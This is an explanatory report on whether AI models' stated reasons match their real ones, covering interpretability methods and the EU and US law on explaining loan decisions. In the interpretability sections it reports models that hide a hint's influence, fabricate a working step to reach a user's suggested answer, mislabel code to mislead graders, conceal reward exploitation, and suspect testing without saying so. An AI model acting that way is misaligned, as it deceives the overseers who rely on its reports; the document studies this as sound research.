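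Reading a model's reasoning can also make predictions of its behaviour worse. Luo and colleagues divided the gain in accuracy from seeing the reasoning by the largest gain possible, so 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 no help. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, two small models scored −0.08 and −0.19, meaning that readers who saw only the answer predicted the models' behaviour better. The models' reasoning had attributed the answer to the subject matter.

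Hase and Potts then used the test to train models. When a piece of reasoning led the reader to a wrong prediction, the model rewrote it, for example to state openly that a professor's opinion had changed its answer. Training then favoured the rewritten version over the original. To make sure that models didn't learn to blame a hint every time, the researchers scored them with

$$\sqrt{\text{hint-driven answers identified} \times \text{other answers correctly cleared}}$$

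where both quantities are shares between 0 and 1. A model that always claims to have followed the hint identifies every hint-driven answer but clears none of the others, so it scores zero. Mehta's instruction to report hints would do badly on this measure.

Training improved the score by about 35 percentage points on questions with hints. On more general questions, such as the same question about a different subject or with "most" changed to "least", the reader's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. Leaving out hints therefore seems to be partly a habit that training can correct, but models learn to disclose hints much more easily than they learn to explain decisions in general. The improvement also didn't carry over from hints for an answer to hints against one. A model trained to disclose the note "Branch manager expects to decline" might still leave out "Branch manager doubts we should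 approve".

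## Looking inside the network for the reasons

A lender that has its model's weights can also look for the reasons in the activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an application. Every method for studying these numbers converts them into something readable, and that conversion can introduce mistakes.

### Probes

The simplest tool is a probe, like the one Boppana and colleagues trained. A researcher could build one to find out whether the lender's model registers a short stay at an address.

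1. Run the model on several thousand applications and save the activations at one layer.
2. Label each application by whether the applicant has lived at the address for less than a year.
3. Fit a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on applications that played no part in step 3.

The fitted rule usually has the form

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the fitted weights, *b* a constant and σ a function that turns any number into a probability.

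High accuracy is only evidence of a correlation, because the model may never use the information that its activations contain. A probe could probably also detect the font name in the file's header, but that would not show that the font led to the refusal. Boppana and colleagues' probe likewise showed that DeepSeek-R1's answer was readable early, but not what had produced it. To test for a cause, researchers can use steering, in which they add the pattern that the probe detects to the activations, or subtract it, and see whether the decision changes.

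### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching tests for causes directly by copying activations from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which for the loan model would go like this.

1. Choose two applications that differ in one respect, such as a clean payment record in one and two missed payments in the other.
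2. Choose a part of the network to test, for example one layer.
3. Run the model on the clean application and save that part's activations.
4. Run it on the other application, but overwrite the same part with the saved activations.
5. See how far the chance of refusal has moved towards the result for the clean application.
6. Repeat for the other parts of the network.

Researchers often report the effect as a share of the original difference:

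$$\text{effect} = \frac{p(\text{missed payments}) - p(\text{after the swap})}{p(\text{missed payments}) - p(\text{clean record})}$$

If the model refuses 90% of the time with missed payments, 20% with a clean record and 55% after the swap, the effect is 0.5. A value of 1 means the swap removed the whole difference.

The direction of the copying matters. Suppose the declined application has two problems, missed payments and a short stay at the address, and the approved one has neither. Suppose also that a different part of the network handles each problem. The researcher copies one part at a time.

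| Rule inside the model | One part copied from the declined run into the approved run | One part copied from the approved run into the declined run |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only if both problems are present | Still approves | Now approves |
| Refuse if either problem is present | Now refuses | Still refuses |

Copying a part from the declined run into the approved run tests whether that part is enough to cause a refusal, and copying in the other direction tests whether the refusal depends on it. A researcher who tried only one direction could miss both parts.

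Networks also contain backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which, after researchers disabled a component, other components compensated for about 70% of its contribution, so it looked less important than it was. A swap can also reveal only the effects of what differs between the two inputs. If both applications show eight months at the address, the experiment can't test whether the time at the address affected the output.

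The details of the method can change the result too. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the interpretation could depend on how researchers altered the input and how they measured the effect. Some researchers replace activations with zeros instead of values from another run. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, warns that this can put a model into states it would never reach in ordinary use.

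### Attribution graphs

Swapping shows where in a network something happens, but not what that part of the network does. Labelling the units one by one doesn't help much, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built a substitute for part of the network from more readable pieces, which they call features. These features are patterns inside the model, not the facts in a file that are scored in feature attribution.

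1. They train the substitute to reproduce the output of the network's layers of simple units, using millions of features of which only a few hundred are active at any token.
2. They run it on one prompt and add an error term wherever it differs from the real model, so that the totals match exactly. The model's attention, which selects the earlier tokens it draws information from, stays as it was in the original run.
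3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one.
4. They discard the weakest contributions, read samples of text on which each remaining feature is active, and give it a label such as "Texas".
5. They suppress or boost features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

In step 3, the contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

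$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a* is how active *s* is and *w* is the strength of the connection. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, much as the points on a scorecard add up to the score.

The first four steps describe causes inside the substitute, so they provide only a hypothesis about the original model. The fifth step tests that hypothesis. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" activated "Texas" in the graph, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

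### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One of the prompts was 36 + 59, which the model answered correctly.

The graph showed two calculations running in parallel. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get an approximate sum near 92. The other used only the last digits. A feature that was active when a number ending in 6 was added to a number ending in 9 indicated that the sum ended in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

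The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the graph showed a different one, and a graph of the longer conversation contained the same features as the first. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add through a separate process. The explanation was partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, but it was wrong about how the model got the 9 in the tens place.

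The results of suppressing features in the original model supported the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98 with high confidence, as if it had kept the rough estimate and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits. Suppressing the approximate features disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit calculation.

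### Working backwards from a hint

The second case involves a chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't work out such a cosine directly. Without help, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. It was apparently guessing, though the researchers couldn't rule out a calculation their method had missed.

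They then told the model that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The true cosine is about 0.755. In the graph, the 0.8 came from the user's 4 and from the 5 the model was about to multiply by. The model had divided the suggested answer by 5 and presented the result as a step towards that answer.

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the user's suggested answer, and each time the model's working ended at the new answer. For comparison, they used a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which the model can find. The graph for that problem showed a real calculation, and wrong suggestions didn't change the final answer, although the model sometimes reconsidered its answer while working.

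A hint test would have shown that the model followed the user's suggestion. The graph also shows that the model constructed a written step from the suggestion. A reader who checked only that step's arithmetic, 0.8 × 5 = 4, would have found nothing wrong. But Lindsey and colleagues chose a case where they already suspected the model was doing this, and they call it somewhat artificial. They also couldn't explain why the model used the hint, because the graphs treat the model's attention patterns as fixed.

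### Where the graphs fall short

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One reason is that the substitute model doesn't fully match the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested the largest substitute they built for a small 18-layer model, using tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly but without great confidence. Without the error terms, the substitute's top prediction matched the original's only half the time. The graphs were better at predicting how features affect each other, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured effects, but their predictions were much worse for effects many layers away.

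The interventions are also a less strict test than they may sound, because the researchers usually suppress whole groups of features at once, try several ranges of layers and keep the range with the largest effect. The procedure guarantees some of the agreement between features, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

The fixed attention causes another problem. Asked to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to investigate further to find features that respond to the correct option and play a crucial role in the answer, and they could still only guess at the full mechanism. A loan decision is also a choice between fixed options based on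 facts earlier in the text, so a graph of the refusal might show little more than a feature for "decline" producing the word "declined".

### Turning activations into sentences

Even a good graph takes a trained person an hour or two to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which produce ordinary prose instead. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study.

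1. A researcher takes the activations for one token at one layer.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, turns them into a few short passages of text.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the original activations.
4. Software measures the error, and training adjusts both copies to reduce it.

If *h* is the list of activations, *V* the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor, the error is

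$$\| h - R(V(h)) \|^2$$

The researchers convert the average error into a score, where 1 means a perfect reconstruction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model. In some early experiments without this training, the text became gibberish while the score kept rising. The finished autoencoders don't seem to rely on a hidden code, since paraphrasing their text or translating it into French reduced the score only slightly.

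The method has led to findings that researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Long before the model wrote any Russian, the verbalizer's text repeatedly referred to the language as if it were the user's first. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

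In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A log would show the mismatch. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this explanation.

Researchers can also intervene by changing some words in the text, having the reconstructor turn both the original and edited versions back into activations, and adding the difference to the model's own activations. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". After an edit that replaced rabbits with mice, it switched to "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time and some of the verses were odd.

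A second intervention bears more directly on why a model made a decision. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became much more common. Because the edit didn't mention any particular answer, this is good evidence that the text reflected something that influenced the choice. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

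### False statements and cost

The verbalizer is a language model and sometimes writes false statements. For example, it may write that a passage names a particular Korean king when the passage is only about Korean history. It was right about the general theme more often than about specific details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

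Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could identify these mistakes because they had the original passage. Nobody has a similar record of what influenced a model's decision. Suppose the verbalizer's output states that the lender's model is concerned about the eight months at the address. That may describe the activations, or the verbalizer may have detected a loan application and added a typical concern. Deleting a true statement from the text usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true.

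The method also takes a lot of computation. Training an autoencoder for an open model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, not counting the preparation. Each activation then requires about 500 tokens of text, so reading every token is impractical for documents longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Considerations missing from the written reasoning

One case comes from the checks described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model had to complete a training task without using a certain programming shortcut. It used the shortcut anyway and labeled its code as not using it. The verbalizer's text described the label as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, but the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

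Models may also suspect that they are being tested and not say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the verbalizer's text showed signs of this suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, although the model never wrote it down. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also reports significant awareness of being tested or graded that was "not always verbalized". A lender's model might therefore treat test applications differently from real ones, and its chain of thought might not reveal it.

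Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurements moved in the expected direction. Measured suspicion fell or stayed the same when the researchers made test questions more realistic, and rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested. The percentages are less reliable than the direction of change. In one test, the method detected less suspicion than the model's responses openly expressed, because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

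The strongest test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, and to conceal this. An automated auditor then tried to discover the motive without seeing the training data. Using an autoencoder raised its success rate from under 3% to between 12% and 15%, so most attempts still failed. The motive did not appear at all in the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer.

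### Checking the interpretations

An interpretation can look convincing even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with sparse autoencoders, which are close relatives of the substitute model behind attribution graphs. A sparse autoencoder approximates each list of activations *x* as

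$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where each *d* is the pattern for one feature, *z* is how strongly that feature is active, and nearly all the *z*'s are zero.

Researchers usually score a feature by having one language model describe it from texts that activate it, then having a model use that description to predict where else the feature will be active. Heap and colleagues found that, in many settings, features from language models with random weights scored about as well as those from trained models. A random network may pass on structure that is already in the text. The random networks' features mostly responded to single words, while trained networks developed broader features in their later layers, but the usual score didn't reflect this difference.

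Other measures can distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looked at how features entering a layer affect the features leaving it. In trained networks, each feature affected far fewer others than in random ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could count how many a sparse autoencoder found. In their more realistic setting, four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three found only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%. The designs found mainly the most common features, so a consideration that affects only a few loan applicants would be among the easiest to miss.

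They then used a real language model to compare fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at or near random values.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions predict where features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| How well single features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely editing features changes the output | 0.72 | 0.73 |

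The last row is the most worrying, because interventions are supposed to be the stronger evidence. A successful edit shows that changing those activations affects the output, but not that the labelled features are the units the model computes with.

A tool can also reproduce everything a network does and still describe the wrong mechanism. The forum post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tested Ameisen and colleagues' kind of substitute on a tiny network whose workings the researchers had set by hand. The network outputs "true" if exactly one of its first two inputs is true and exactly one of its last two is. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results.

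The researchers trained the substitute on all 16 possible inputs, and it reproduced the network's output perfectly. But it had no active features in the second layer. It went straight from the inputs to the answer, like a lookup table, although the real network would have failed without its second layer's only unit. The training method encourages such shortcuts because it penalises active features but adds almost no penalty when a feature that is already active also supplies the output of a later layer.

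This was a week's work on a toy problem, and the evidence from real language models is indirect. In graphs of Gemma 2 made with this kind of substitute, nearly all the influence came from the first two layers, while the influence was spread evenly when the substitute handled each layer separately. The problem matters when checking whether a model went through an intermediate step, such as classing an applicant as unstable before declining them. The Dallas result is less vulnerable because replacing Texas with California in the original model changed the answer to the right city.

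### How much of a frontier model these methods cover

The closest thing to a coverage figure is the quarter of prompts reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in 2024. Autoencoders have since given researchers readings from much larger models, but each reading covers one layer at one token and can't show how the model combined the facts. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's 2025 summary of the work on graphs, acknowledges that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do. The newer tools have found individual considerations inside frontier models but haven't produced a full account of how such a model reaches its decisions.

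A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of absence. Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant likelihood that their method would miss a computation that matters for safety, and the same caution applies to a lender looking for the influence of a postcode.

All of these methods also need access to the activations, which companies with closed models don't normally give their customers. A lender with an open-weight model could use an autoencoder, and Anthropic has released trained ones for several such models. If the autoencoder's text repeatedly mentioned the eight months at the address, the lender would have reason to suspect that the letter about missed payments was wrong. It could then rerun the application with a longer stay.

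## What the law demands of explanations, records and claims

Suppose a lender says it refused a loan because of two missed payments. Whether the law requires that to be the real reason depends on where the applicant lives and how the lender made the decision. Three European Union laws and one American law could give the applicant a right to reasons.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the applicant can obtain |
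|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and effects of the processing, and a review |
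| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes them | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Refusals of credit, however the lender reached them | The specific principal reasons |

The GDPR's rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing can apply even when a person gives the final approval. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that an automated score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore can't count on avoiding these rules by having a loan officer quickly approve the model's draft. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, points out that the Consumer Credit Directive has a lower threshold,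 because automated processing only has to be involved.

### A refused phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading judgment on what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency sent her a score and told her it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic facts about her. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this wasn't enough. The agency provided nothing more, and CK went to court in Vienna to have the ruling enforced.

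The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's account was false. The score it had sent CK indicated very good credit, but the actual profiling had led to her being refused. A court-appointed expert said the agency should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have checked whether the agency had used the formula it disclosed.

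On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

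"Actually applied" in effect requires the explanation to be faithful. The CJEU also concluded that if the real profiling in CK's case differed from what the agency had told her, the agency had to explain the real profiling. The ruling weakens an objection in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026), which cites work from 2017 for the view that data protection rights give weak guarantees because they don't require explanations to be faithful to the model.

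The objection still applies to enforcement. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the agency's account. The CJEU's answer did not include such a right, although it confirmed that she could check whether the personal data in her file were correct. An applicant is therefore entitled to a faithful explanation, but apparently not to the information needed to test it.

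A counterfactual explanation can be true but incomplete if it names only one change that would have altered the decision. The CJEU held only that a national court could find such an explanation sufficient, so it's unclear how many of the possible changes a lender has to disclose.

The agency had also argued that it could withhold further details as trade secrets. The CJEU held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. In the American case about COMPAS, by contrast, the defendant's lack of access counted for less partly because the judge had no more information than he did. Under the European procedure, someone who could test the company's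 explanation at least gets to see the formula.

Before this judgment, some national courts had required less disclosure. According to Górski, an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the overall weights its system gave to each factor. These weights can mislead an individual, because income might carry half the weight across all applicants even when the credit record decided that person's case. The CJEU has since described the right as covering the result in the person's own case as well as how the system works, so overall weights alone may no longer be enough.

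### The newer European rights

The explanation right in the Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Its wording closely follows the GDPR's, so the CJEU's reading of the GDPR will probably carry over. The directive also requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances, and to use only what is necessary and proportionate. An applicant who learns that eight months at an address counted against them could argue that the lender shouldn't have used this fact, but would have no reason to raise it if told only about missed payments.

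Article 86 of the AI Act is less clear about faithfulness. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that a model read the application and drafted a decision, and that a loan officer reviewed and approved it. This accurately describes the system's role, but it covers the "main elements of the decision" only if those are the steps in the procedure rather than the reasons for the refusal. *Déjà vu?*, a legal comparison of the AI Act and the GDPR, concludes that Article 86 adds to the GDPR's protection despite their similarities.

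Article 86 of the EU AI Act may add little in lending, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead for credit scoring. Article 86 would be more useful to someone turned down for a job.

It is also uncertain when people can start using Article 86. In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), a law firm briefing, notes that other application dates have not changed. Article 86 was not postponed, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk won't apply to lending or hiring until December 2027. A company could argue that no system legally falls under Article 86 until then.

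### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, Regulation B, require American lenders to give specific principal reasons for refusing credit, and lenders had to give reasons long before they used neural networks. In a circular announced in May 2022, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), a law firm summary, explains that this applies even if the lender can't identify the reasons. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) told lenders not to tick a reason on the bureau's sample form if it isn't the real one.

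The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. This removed its advice on complex models but left the statute and Regulation B in place. The official commentary on Regulation B, which is separate from the circulars, requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender therefore breaks the rule if its letter cites missed payments when it considered only the applicant's address.

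The commentary is less strict about what a letter has to explain. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the stay was too short or how much it mattered. The lender can also choose how to pick the principal reasons from a scoring system. For example, it can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who just passed or for all applicants.

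These methods can give different answers. In the scorecard example, the applicant scored 515 and needed 540. The averages below are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −90 | −80 | 10 | −30 | 60 |
| Time at address | −15 | −2 | 13 | −5 | 10 |
| Income | +20 | +25 | 5 | +28 | 8 |

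The first method ranks the address highest and the second ranks the missed payments highest. But a longer stay at the address would have raised the score only to 530, still a refusal, while one fewer missed payment would have brought approval. The letter would probably mention both, since the commentary discourages only lists of more than four reasons. A lender could still follow an accepted method, name only factors it had scored, and list first one whose improvement would not have changed the decision. The choice of baseline causes the same problem for attribution scores.

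### What a right to an explanation is for

A lender can satisfy rules like these without telling the applicant anything useful. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". His earlier research found that lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of tools such as LIME and SHAP, which engineers mostly use to find faults in their models. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal scholars assessed explanations from such tools. The researchers couldn't say that any one of the methods complied with the GDPR. The scholars' judgments depended closely on whether an explanation would help people exercise their rights.

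*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is more optimistic and ranks explanation methods by how well their properties match the Act's requirements. It defines explanation broadly, so a legal explanation may go beyond causes and address an average customer instead of a particular person. A method could rank well without showing this applicant whether the address mattered.

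Górski thinks companies should justify their decisions rather than describe how they reached them, a distinction he borrows from the philosophy of science. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not a record of the neurons that fired during the case. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply report that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard.

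A justification would give the applicant reasons to contest, but it could also be written to fit any decision, whatever had caused it. Górski suggests that a language model could write justifications from the applicant's file and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about using a second model to write the explanations applies here. The agency in CK's case had also offered a simple account that appears to have been wrong.

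Justification would protect applicants much better if the lender were bound by the reasons it gave. If an applicant proved that the missed payments belonged to someone else, the lender would then have to withdraw the refusal or start again. But if the lender could keep the refusal and cite the applicant's address instead, disproving the first reason would gain the applicant very little.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, by Huang and Grote, defines contestability as having information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong or describe the model's internal logic.

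The CJEU partly agrees with them. It held that, where a decision is fully automated, the main purpose of the GDPR right is to let people give their views and contest the decision. But it added that people can't do this properly unless they first understand the reasons for the decision.

Huang and Grote also show why information that helps someone get approved next time may be useless for contesting a refusal. "Pay your bills on time" is useful advice, but an applicant told "If you had been a man, we would have approved you" would have strong grounds for a complaint. A lender that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose could give only the first kind without saying anything false.

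Even a willing lender would struggle to disclose everything relevant, because characteristics can matter in combination. Changing an applicant's race alone or gender alone might make no difference, while changing both brings approval. For *n* yes-or-no characteristics that a lender should not use, the number of combinations to test is

$$2^n - 1$$

Three characteristics give 7 possible combinations to test, and ten give 1,023. Huang and Grote propose letting applicants choose some of the tests themselves, which avoids having to put all the results in a letter.

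Freiesleben and colleagues argue that people in the EU already have legal rights to some of the evidence they need to overturn a decision. The clearest example is evidence of an error in their personal data, which the GDPR lets them see and have corrected. Legal support is less certain for evidence that equally good models disagree, because the CJEU's judgment does not require a lender to train many such models and report how often they disagree.

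An explanation meant to help people contest a decision still needs to be faithful to the model. An applicant who relies on a counterfactual needs it to be true of the model that made the decision. This requires much less than explaining the whole mechanism, and a lender can meet the requirement by rerunning the application with the changes the counterfactual describes.

### Duties to keep records

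Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The Act's rules on records do not require reasons for the system's decisions. Article 12 sets a minimum list of log entries only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. A lending system's logs must provide traceability appropriate to its purpose, and it is open to argument whether that includes items such as the policy pages the model retrieved.

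Article 13 comes closer to requiring explainability. Developers must make high-risk systems transparent enough for the businesses using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's limitations and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. "Where applicable" seems to allow systems without that ability. The developer owes this duty to the lender, so the applicant gets nothing from it directly.

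Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws.

Many high-risk systems may remain exempt for longer, because the Act covers a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender that installs its system in November 2027 could use it for years without having to meet Article 12. How long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying language model, which suppliers may do several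 times a year, counts as a significant change.

When the rules apply, they should help with the problem Jankov and Piernot described, in which several firms each hold part of the evidence. The provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers must agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A software firm that sells a lending system would thus have grounds to demand the model version from the company running the model.

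Regulators will be able to ask for more than applicants can. For some systems, including those built into very large online platforms, the EU's AI Office can order companies to give access to their AI and explain it, and can fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. High-risk systems provided by regulated financial institutions generally come under national financial supervisors instead.

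Canada is also leaving the matter to its financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions. Under Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, the Office expects banks, insurers and other federally regulated institutions to keep an inventory of their models, including AI models, and to manage the risks from design to retirement. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, describes this as institutions having to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. The guideline governs the relationship between an institution and its supervisor, so it doesn't give a declined applicant a right to an explanation.

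### Claims in advertising and to investors

A company that advertises its AI as "not a black box" must also follow the general rules against deception. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. Securities law prohibits materially false or misleading statements to investors. Investment advisers must be able to substantiate material facts in their advertisements if the Securities and Exchange Commission asks.

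In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over statements about AI. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in AI that helped choose investments, but the commission found that Delphia had no such capability. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

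The Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay concerned the performance of a service the company had advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the commission's complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the commission finalised its order in February 2025.

The Delphia case was about whether the company had the AI it described, and the DoNotPay case was about how well the product worked. Neither concerned explainability, but the same principles would apply to a lender that advertised "every letter gives you the real reason". If the lender had never tested whether its letters were faithful, it would have trouble showing a reasonable basis for the claim. "Not a black box" would be harder to challenge by itself, because the company could say it meant only that it publishes documentation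 or keeps logs.

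## How to audit a claim that a system is not a black box

An auditor can't test the claim "not a black box" until the lender says which of the phrase's four meanings it intends, because a different result would count against each one.

| The lender's claim | A result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| "We disclose how it was built" | Internal records contradict the published account of the training data or the oversight |
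| "We record what it did" | For some decision in a random sample, the lender can't produce the model version, or the hashes don't match |
| "It gives the real reasons" | Letters leave out facts that would have reversed the decision, more often than an agreed limit allows |
| "We understand how it decides" | People who have the lender's account of the model predict the effect of a change no better than people who don't |

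Suppose the lender makes the third claim and advertises that "every letter gives you the real reason". A single false letter would refute that claim if it were taken literally, so the lender may prefer to defend a rate of faithful letters. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests someone built. The rate of faithful letters also depends on the test used, so the auditor and the lender need to agree on the test before either sees a result. They agree to test whether at least 95% of letters mention the address in cases where a longer stay there would have turned a refusal into an approval.

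### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) compares auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs with auditors who can also examine the weights and activations. It adds a third kind of access, to documents, code, data and staff knowledge about how the developer built and deployed the system. Language models also allow a level of access between the first two, at which the auditor can read the raw chain of thought and the logs.

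| Access | What the auditor can establish | What remains open |
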